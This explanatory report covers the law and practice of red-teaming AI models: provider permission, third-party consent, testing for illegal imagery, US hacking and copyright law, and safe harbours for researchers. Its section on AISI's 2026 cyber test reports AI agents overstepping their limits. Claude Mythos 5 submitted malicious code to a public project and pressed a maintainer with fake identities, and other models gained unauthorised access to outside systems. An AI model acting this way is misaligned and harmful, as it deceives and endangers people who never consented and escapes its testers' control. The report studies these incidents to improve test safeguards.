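The exclusions also hinder defenders. A hospital in an excluded country may run the same software as one in Ohio and face the same criminals, who can buy or steal access, or jailbreak a less well-defended model. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Until then, the hospital's security team can use the standard models where they are available, or download an open-weight model, which requires no proof of identity.

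## What can a provider's permission not cover?

A company can give permission only for what it controls. Anthropic can let a tester jailbreak Claude because it runs the model and wrote the rule against jailbreaking. If Mina Okafor, the invented tester from Northgate Security, gets an exploit from Claude this way, she still needs the owner's permission to try it on someone else's server.

| What a test affects | Who can permit it |
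|---|---|
| The model's safeguards | The provider |
| A product built on the model | The operator, and often the provider too |
| Someone else's server, website or software project | Its owner |
| Someone's messages or personal details | That person, or the law |
| Images that are a crime to make | The state |
| Sending a restricted model abroad | The provider's government |

These limits matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with internet access can reach a stranger's system while the tester isn't watching. An exploit written by a chatbot does nothing until somebody runs it.

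### Models that reached strangers' systems

AISI, the British institute that tests advanced models, regularly puts AI agents on a simulated network and asks them to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026, it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. As a trusted partner of the developers, it could switch off the classifiers that normally block help with hacking. It also gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

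In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

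Mythos 5 exceeded the scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The developers had agreed to tests of their models, and AISI could authorise attacks on its own simulated network. But GitHub, where the agent submitted the code, had not agreed to take part, and it later confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms. The maintainer and the other people the agent tried to contact had not agreed either. Anthropic couldn't have consented on behalf of GitHub or any of these people.

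A human penetration tester would hardly take the lack of a rule against deceiving strangers as permission to deceive them. The agents arguably broke no explicit rule, since AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported, to avoid the internet. It hadn't been clear to AISI that models trained to act as people intend would need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of scope, but agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

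AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees that the actions were unsanctioned and affected real people and organisations. In August, AISI had been unsure whether the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario. In AISI's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this by recreating the test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

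A limit in the prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough. A model can be following a rule against attacking outsiders and still mistake a real one for a simulation. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic had already found a different kind of failure in tests built by one of its partners. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as in AISI's test, but nobody had meant to connect them to the internet.

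| | AISI's test | Anthropic's partner's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Due to a misconfiguration |
| What the model knew | Nobody had told it to avoid the internet | It had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet |
| Extent | 19 actions in 10 runs | Four incidents |
| How the testers found out | A security alert about data leaving a test system | Searches of old transcripts |

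The partner's mistake makes the models' behaviour somewhat easier to excuse, since they had false information about where they were, but it makes no difference to the owners of the systems, who hadn't agreed to any test.

### What the testers changed

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had interacted with. It also contacted others who were affected and planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

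AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and says staff must now justify each decision to allow it. It said it was adding finer controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

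Anthropic's own search shows how easily a developer can miss such an incident. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, which it disclosed on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no further cases as severe, and says it has notified everyone affected.

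It is unclear who would have to pay if a test like these did serious damage. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure. The developer supplied the model, the tester gave it the task and internet access, and the agent can't be sued. The British government is considering how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A rule on near misses would help because the target of a failed attack may not know it happened.

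### Output that is a crime to make

An exploit is usually lawful to write and keep, so a tester who gets one from a model mainly has to worry about what happens to it next. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material, however, is itself an offence. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this applies to AI-generated images under British law. Such images often show real children, and offenders also use them for grooming and blackmail.

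A provider can promise not to close a tester's account for producing such an image, but it cannot waive the criminal law. The tester's motive doesn't remove the legal risk either. Testers could commit an offence by creating criminal imagery inadvertently, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, wanted to test models itself.

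This makes it very difficult to test the safeguard properly, because a failure produces an illegal image, which the tester can't lawfully keep as evidence or send to the provider. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". As a result, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a repair has worked, according to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

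### Britain's authorised testers

Only the state can permit what the criminal law forbids. In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people it has authorised to investigate whether someone has built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or to test whether an ordinary tool can make it.

The Act passed on April 29, 2026, and section 111 came into force on June 29. The section lets ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve before they take effect. Ministers must then authorise particular testers. Until the regulations are in effect and it has been authorised, a developer that produces an illegal image is in the same legal position as before the Act.

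The Act doesn't name any testers. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the Home Office says ministers could also authorise civil servants. AISI expects the government to choose only a small number of organisations, so even a skilled independent researcher seems unlikely to qualify.

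The detailed conditions are left to the regulations and ministers. AISI and the Home Office planned to design them with experts from industry, child protection, law enforcement and universities. They wanted the conditions to stop material from leaking, set clear limits on each test and protect the testers' wellbeing. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to cover its costs.

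Like a provider's written authorisation, the scheme has named testers, a scope and a right to withdraw, but the penalties are different. A provider can close the account of a tester who breaks its conditions, whereas the regulations can make a breach a criminal offence punishable with a fine. A tester who goes beyond the authorisation might also lose the defence to the original, much more serious offence, depending on how ministers draft the defence.

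The original proposal covered only tools for making abuse images, but Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had extended it to advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The Act's list of offences includes requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, so a tester may need the defence even if the model refuses. The list doesn't include computer misuse, so an authorised tester would have no special right to break into a server where such images were stored.

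The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI model adapted to make abuse images. That offence wasn't yet in force in August, but the testing power already covered it, so an authorised charity could eventually examine such a model without committing the offence.

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but argued that testing should be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers who care least about the problem can choose not to apply. Compulsory testing would reach them, but more people would then produce and handle the material, with more chances for it to leak. A reasonable compromise might be to require the tests but have only a few specialist organisations carry them out.

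Even compulsory tests before release would miss some misuse. AISI notes that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly models with public weights.

### The United States

OpenAI says that red-teaming with even simulated material is illegal in the United States, which would make American law less favourable to testers. The company doesn't treat its own consent as making any difference.

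A British authorisation wouldn't solve the problem for an American company, because the defence applies only to offences under the laws of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. If an authorised charity in Cambridge sent prompts to a model running on servers in Virginia, the resulting image could exist in both countries, so the charity and the provider would need advice on American law before starting. Running a copy of the model in Britain might avoid this, but the provider would have to be willing to send it there, and that can create other problems.

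### Other companies' terms

Many tests use services that belong to neither the tester nor the provider. Northgate might test whether the bank's chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document on a file-sharing website. Even if the bank, OpenRouter and Anthropic all agreed to this, the website's operator could still close Northgate's account for uploading a malicious file.

An agent makes such breaches more likely because it can choose services that nobody planned to use. AISI's agents used GitHub and also sent messages and files through an online transfer service. AISI could hardly have obtained permission from every company whose service an agent might try, so the only practical solution is to decide in advance which services the agent can reach.

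### Personal data

A test can also collect information about people who have nothing to do with it. The agent in AISI's test researched who the software project's maintainers were before contacting them, so the test records presumably contained details about them. AISI needed those details for its investigation, but the maintainers had never agreed to supply them.

British and European data protection law requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. The person's consent can be one, but a provider's permission to jailbreak its model can't replace that consent. Okafor could face the same problem without an agent if a jailbroken model output a real person's phone number. Anthropic's permission would cover the prompt that produced the number, but wouldn't entitle her to show the number at a conference.

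### Export controls and governments

A provider and a tester in different countries may both want a test that a government opposes. The Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release. It has since reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of October 11.

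Export controls have legal force, and a provider's contract with a foreign tester can't override them. In June 2026, they led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. An authorisation for a restricted model should therefore state which countries the testers and computers are in. Logging in during a trip abroad, or showing the model to a colleague from another country, could raise a legal question that the provider can't settle alone.

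### What a careful authorisation adds

The bank's short authorisation was for a chatbot. It would need extra terms to let Northgate test an agent, and the incidents of 2026 suggest what those terms should be.

The first is a test environment that someone has confirmed is isolated. Anthropic's partner told the models that they had no internet access, and everyone involved apparently believed it. The authorisation could require a tester to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run and again whenever the settings change.

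If an agent needs tools from the internet, staff can download them beforehand and put copies in its environment. A list of approved websites is weaker protection. Programmers get tools from GitHub, for example, but Mythos 5 also submitted its malicious code there. A better rule would let an agent download from such a site but not send anything to it.

A test isolated from the internet may underestimate what an attacker with internet access could do. AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. Some loss is probably unavoidable, but it seems acceptable when the alternative is experimenting on strangers.

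The agent should also have test accounts and simulated people to interact with, and no ability to create accounts elsewhere. If a model attacks simulated people, its developer can say the model knew they weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the attack as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people.

Some tests involve a real person or system, and the testers then need consent from whoever controls it. If the aim is to see whether people notice an attack, asking them first would spoil the result, so companies have a senior manager consent without telling the staff. An open-source project may have no manager who can consent for its maintainers. Testers could instead copy the project's code to a private server and hire programmers who agree to review a month of submissions without knowing which ones are part of the test.

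Finally, the authorisation should require testers to stop and to notify outsiders if something goes wrong. AISI reacted quickly after an alert on July 28, but the agents had been acting out of scope since July 25. A duty to stop is of little use unless a person or an automated monitor watches the agent as it works. The authorisation should also specify who will contact the affected people and how soon, so that the provider and the tester don't each wait for the other.

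Notification requires keeping records, which conflicts with the usual advice to delete a test's results promptly. The bank's draft requires deletion 30 days after the final report. Under a similar rule, Anthropic might have deleted the transcripts of the January incident long before August, when it found them. For a test with an agent, Northgate could delete any dangerous output early but keep an encrypted log of every outside system the agent contacted.

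## What protects researchers who test without permission?

A tester without permission must rely on the limits of the law, the provider's restraint and any promises the provider has published. Suppose Mina Okafor, the invented tester from Northgate Security, tries a jailbreak on a public chatbot from her own account without permission. It works, and she reports it to the provider the next morning. She could lose her account or face a claim for breach of contract. Less probably, she could face legal action under laws against breaking into computers or getting around digital locks.

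| Risk in the United States | Who can act | What might protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Losing her account | The provider | An appeal, or a promise not to ban good-faith testers |
| A claim for breach of contract | The provider | A waiver of the terms she broke |
| A lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The provider, or anyone whose system she reached | A statement that her testing was authorised |
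| Prosecution under the same act | The government | The Justice Department's charging policy |
| A claim under section 1201 of the copyright statute | Usually a copyright owner | The Copyright Office's reasoning in 2024 |

Okafor is much more likely to lose her account than to end up in court. The provider can close it in minutes, without hiring a lawyer or proving that she caused any loss. This may also disrupt her other work, because researchers often need the same account for all of it. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons.

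Longpre and colleagues describe one case, in which Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation and kept the subscription fees. According to the paper, such losses quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address.

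A claim for breach of contract is less likely, because the company would normally have to show that the breach caused it a loss, and a few prompts cost very little. But the threat of a lawsuit can still deter researchers, even if the company never sues. Midjourney warned in its 2023 terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

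### What "without authorization" means

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access they have, and it allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Congress didn't define "without authorization" or write the law with chatbots in mind.

Okafor logs in to her own account and types a message, which the provider invited her to do, so the case against her is much less simple than if she had stolen a password. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, someone entitled to use a chatbot doesn't become a hacker just by using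 it in a forbidden way. However, the Court left open whether contract terms can limit authorised access or only technical barriers can.

A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington considered researchers' plan to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination. It concluded that breaking a website's terms of service in this way would not be a crime under the act. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

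Okafor's position gets worse if the provider bans her and she opens a second account, because a ban withdraws her permission much more clearly than a line in the terms does. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had continued to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Testing prompt injection on somebody else's agent is even riskier, because the owner of the mailbox never gave her any access.

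In most civil cases, the provider would also have to show losses of at least $5,000. That would be hard if it had lost only the computing power for a few prompts, but the cost of investigating an incident can also count.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated, but they argue that the risk is real. One of their examples is the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT when it investigated the model. This shows that a provider may call unwelcome testing "hacking" when that helps it in court, but it is weaker evidence that a provider would sue an independent researcher who had reported a flaw.

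### The Justice Department's promise

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the act. Research counts as good faith if the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, tries to avoid harming anyone, and uses the findings mainly to make systems of that kind safer. Okafor seems to meet these conditions if her jailbreak exposes a security flaw and she reports it privately.

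The policy gives less guidance on other AI research. A tester who finds that a chatbot ranks job applicants by race has found a serious flaw, but probably not a security flaw. HackerOne, the bug bounty company, asked the department to explain how its policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

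It is also only a policy about whom federal prosecutors charge. A later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

### The petition for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let people bypass the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne and other supporters asked for it to cover harmful output more generally. They worried that the security exemption wouldn't protect someone who tested a model for output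 such as sexual imagery.

Their opponents, including groups representing app makers and the entertainment industry, argued that the proposal was too broad and might cover DVD players with AI features. They also argued that terms of service, not digital locks, were stopping the research, and that the Copyright Office had no power over those terms.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with this last point and recommended denying the petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains her reasons by going through the barriers researchers said they had to circumvent.

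| Barrier | How researchers got past it | Why section 1201 didn't seem to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's | Most federal trial courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even without permission |
| Limits on the number of requests | Waiting longer between requests, or changing internet address | Waiting is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it, and these limits don't control access to a work in the sense the statute requires |
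| Safeguards on the model's output | Jailbreak prompts | Safeguards don't lock users out, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The reasoning about safeguards matters most to someone in Okafor's position. A digital lock normally requires a key, such as a password, but a chatbot's safeguards don't, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through them and produce an answer. Perlmutter also found no sign that a cleverly written prompt disables the safeguards or is processed differently from other prompts. If a company punishes someone for a jailbreak, it does so based on its interpretation of its terms of service.

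Perlmutter thought the research was valuable and probably wouldn't infringe copyright. But an exemption from section 1201 couldn't make a company restore a closed account. The Librarian accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The reason the researchers lost the petition may therefore help them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that someone threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt can now cite the ruling in their defence. An exemption would have been safer, because a court could disagree with Perlmutter, who ruled on what she called a thin record. Her reasoning also doesn't protect people who hack a login system. The Center adds that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated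 to security probably remains illegal.

Perlmutter invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. For the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposals, and the new exemptions will run from October 2027. Gayed reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) that the security research exemption is among those the office intends to renew.

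### Britain and the European Union

Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. If the defence covers only security vulnerabilities, it may leave out the same AI research that the American policy leaves out.

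The European Union relies more on permission. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on personal data and disclosure. But the companies decide which applicants to accept, so the code does little for someone like Okafor who never applied.

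### Seven developers compared

Since the law leaves so much to providers, Longpre and colleagues examined what seven of them promised outside researchers in early 2024. All seven had usage policies that restricted testing, and none had a legal safe harbour that clearly covered both research on a model's behaviour and research on ordinary security flaws.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explained in detail how it enforced its rules | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
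|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Mainly security and privacy | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbour, but allowed adversarial tests if testers reported violations | No | No | No |

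No company did all three things listed in the last columns. Anthropic published how it enforced its rules but had no appeals process for researchers it banned. Midjourney allowed appeals, but a banned researcher would not know what to argue against.

Some companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for protection, because well-connected applicants seemed to do better and others might never get an answer. OpenAI's red-teaming network is similarly limited. CyberScoop reports that the company selects members by application and commissions their work, which for some takes as little as five to ten hours a year.

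### How much bans deter research

Longpre and colleagues argue that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages useful work. In informal discussions, researchers described waiting to see what others did without being punished and then copying their methods. Some chose milder tests than they thought the risks warranted, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish.

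These accounts come from the authors and their colleagues, who all chose to do the research anyway. Longpre and colleagues point out that people who gave up the idea aren't included. The sample can't show how many people did so.

The clearest example of account bans limiting research comes from *Masterkey*, a jailbreaking study that supporters of the copyright petition cited. Its researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment and ran a smaller test on it, partly because Ernie was designed for Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. But they also attacked chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and didn't report any trouble.

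The risk of a ban can also affect which models researchers study. Much of the work that Longpre and colleagues knew of used Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could download it and test it without an account to lose. Researchers also concentrated on OpenAI's models, because many people used them and OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. If bans push researchers towards models they can download, the public learns less about products from companies that enforce their rules strictly.

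In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, told the Copyright Office that the number of signatories indicated that a chilling effect was highly likely. The letter shows that many people were worried, but it doesn't show that any of them had abandoned a project.

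Perlmutter found no example of a project abandoned because of section 1201, and she noted that Southen had finished the Midjourney investigation by opening two more accounts. Her reply is fair as a response to a claim about copyright law. It is a weak response to the complaint about bans, because a researcher shouldn't have to evade a ban to finish a study, and doing so may increase the risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

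In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) respond to the objection that academics publish plenty of jailbreaks anyway. They say much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This seems plausible, but they don't measure it. There is reasonable evidence that account bans influence which models people test and how, but much weaker evidence that fear of a lawsuit stops them from testing.

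### A legal safe harbour and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue or threaten anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any of its terms that forbid the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

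Okafor, the researcher, would also have to stay within scope, avoid disrupting the service, promptly report what she found, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. The company's promise would protect her only from action by the company, so it wouldn't cover criminal imagery or an attack on a third party's system.

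The protection would cover any researcher who kept to the conditions. Okafor would not need approval in advance, and a court could decide afterwards whether she had kept to them.

The technical safe harbour would protect accounts. It is harder to run because the provider has to decide quickly, without waiting for a court, when an account starts sending jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues suggest involving trusted outside organisations, such as universities. In one version, these organisations would approve researchers, give them access through their own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way to give academics access to data about social media users.

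In another version, researchers would register their names, API keys, topics and dates before starting. When the provider's detector flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the prompts matched the stated project and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A researcher who still got suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

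Registration would give the provider the advance list it needs to tell testers from attackers, but this version of the proposal brings back a kind of permission. Okafor, testing on her own one evening, wouldn't have registered and might not belong to a recognised institution, so the technical safe harbour probably wouldn't protect her, though the legal one could. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies could choose too few partners or leave out their critics.

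### Who judges good faith

Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call removing this condition the most important requirement of a legal safe harbour.

They object that the company has an interest in the answer. Suppose Okafor reports a jailbreak that embarrasses the provider a week before a product launch. She thinks she collected only enough answers to prove the flaw, but the provider thinks she collected too many. If the provider alone decides, it can withdraw its promise just when she needs it. Even a company that never abuses this power can't reassure her much, because she has to decide whether to test before she knows how it will judge her.

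Companies also have a reasonable concern that they may have to act, without a hearing, against an attacker who claims to be a researcher. That is a reason to let them suspend an account temporarily, but it doesn't explain why they should also make the final decision on whether they can sue.

### What has changed since 2024

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. That extension is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing. Cohere, which had allowed adversarial tests, now generally prohibits jailbreaking without authorisation.

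Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that several other companies had said they would change nothing until the government required it. Klyman's group asked Congress to add generative AI to a proposed safe harbour for research on social media, and to extend the Defense Department's AI bug bounties from security flaws to unsafe behaviour. They acknowledged that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't be enough alone, since researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

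In 2025, Longpre and a wider group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which shifted the focus from protecting testers to handling what they find. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw affects. Without such a system, if Okafor's jailbreak worked on several companies' models, she would have to contact each company and work out whether its rules protected her.

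### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard promise that companies can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also supports researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. HackerOne says the promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and tests for unintended output from the model, which a safe harbour for ordinary security research may leave out.

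HackerOne's guidance addresses several complaints about earlier safe harbours. It recommends that protection apply by default. Some companies protect researchers only after the researchers accept certain terms, often when submitting a report, so it is unclear whether the testing that led to the report was covered. Under HackerOne's approach, Okafor would be protected from the start of her testing if she was acting in good faith.

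The company also can't decide by itself that she wasn't. She and the company should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to established practice in security research. This is much better than "sole discretion", but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if the two also disagree about established practice, so they might still end up in court.

A company also cannot remove the protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. Clear evidence of bad faith would still defeat Okafor's claim, because the protection would never have applied.

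Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, which is the most important limit for people who test models. A company could display HackerOne's badge while allowing people to test only its website and mobile app. The promise also covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the bank with the chatbot adopted it, researchers would have the bank's promise about its own product, but not Anthropic's about Claude.

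HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. An exemption from the terms of service might make a ban harder to justify, but the announcement includes nothing like the registration and appeals that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The safe harbour therefore mainly protects researchers from legal action, which is less likely than a suspension.

Companies also have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes. The announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI version, and it lists Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as HackerOne customers. Researchers can look for the badge shown on the page of any programme that has adopted the AI safe harbour, and should also read the scope.

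### The case against broad protection

The obvious objection to protecting people who test without permission is that attackers can pose as researchers. The spies who used Claude in 2025 told it they were doing defensive work, and a safe harbour would give people like them another cover story.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects only those who keep to its conditions. Someone who uses a jailbreak to steal files, or never reports it, would be judged afterwards to have broken them and could still be sued or prosecuted. This is convincing on legal liability. A company's terms of service were never likely to deter a spy in another country, so a promise not to sue honest researchers gives that spy very little.

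The reply works less well for accounts. If a provider leaves a suspicious account open because its owner might be a researcher, an attacker may get a working exploit before anyone finds out. Registration reduces this risk but excludes many of the people broad protection is meant to help. A provider could instead suspend unregistered accounts quickly and restore those whose owners turn out to have reported a flaw.

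Dangerous findings can also spread. FAR.AI's tests suggest that finding a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model takes substantial resources, so anyone who publishes a working one gives it to people who couldn't have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and, without the testing, nobody else would know about them.

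The argument for protecting researchers who test without permission is much stronger when it covers only testing and private reporting. Longpre and colleagues warn that bans can leave honest researchers knowing less about weaknesses than malicious people do, and the safe harbour they propose includes a confidentiality period.

It is still unclear how many more attackers would get through, and how many more flaws researchers would report. Longpre and colleagues say the trade-off needs more empirical study. Providers could help by publishing how many of the accounts they suspend turn out to belong to researchers.

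### Pliny the Liberator

Any of these proposals would be hard to apply to the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who has published jailbreaks without the companies' permission but in July 2026 announced a decision to withhold one.

Pliny and Okafor face much the same legal risk when writing a jailbreak prompt in their own accounts. The Copyright Office's reasoning applies to both, as does the uncertainty about whether breaking the terms of service can count as unauthorised access. Their cases differ in what happens after the jailbreak works.

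Pliny's publications arguably serve the public. They show that a company's safeguards are weaker than people may have assumed, and they put pressure on the company to fix them. They also don't depend on the company's goodwill, which matters if it tends to ignore private reports. But anyone can copy a published prompt, including people who want to do harm. Longpre and colleagues' conditions would require a researcher to report the jailbreak first and keep it confidential for an agreed period. So someone who published a working jailbreak immediately would probably lose the protection, however good their motives were.

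Withholding a jailbreak avoids that problem but doesn't meet all the conditions either. If the provider never receives the prompt, the flaw stays open, and the announcement may encourage others to look for it. Reporting the jailbreak privately to the provider would protect users better than withholding it.

Safe harbour protection should depend on Pliny's conduct with each jailbreak, not on whether Pliny as a person deserves it. It could protect a jailbreak that Pliny reported privately but not one that Pliny posted the same day it worked. This would give Pliny a reason to report the next one, and a permanent ban would remove that reason. The provider could still suspend Pliny's account after a dangerous publication, and offer to restore it if Pliny agreed to the same disclosure rules as everyone else.

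## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

Reporting a jailbreak privately protects users only if the recipient correctly judges how urgent it is. In June 2026, Anthropic thought a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was minor, but the US government treated it as a threat to national security, and Fable 5 went offline worldwide three days after its launch.

### From Amazon's test to the White House

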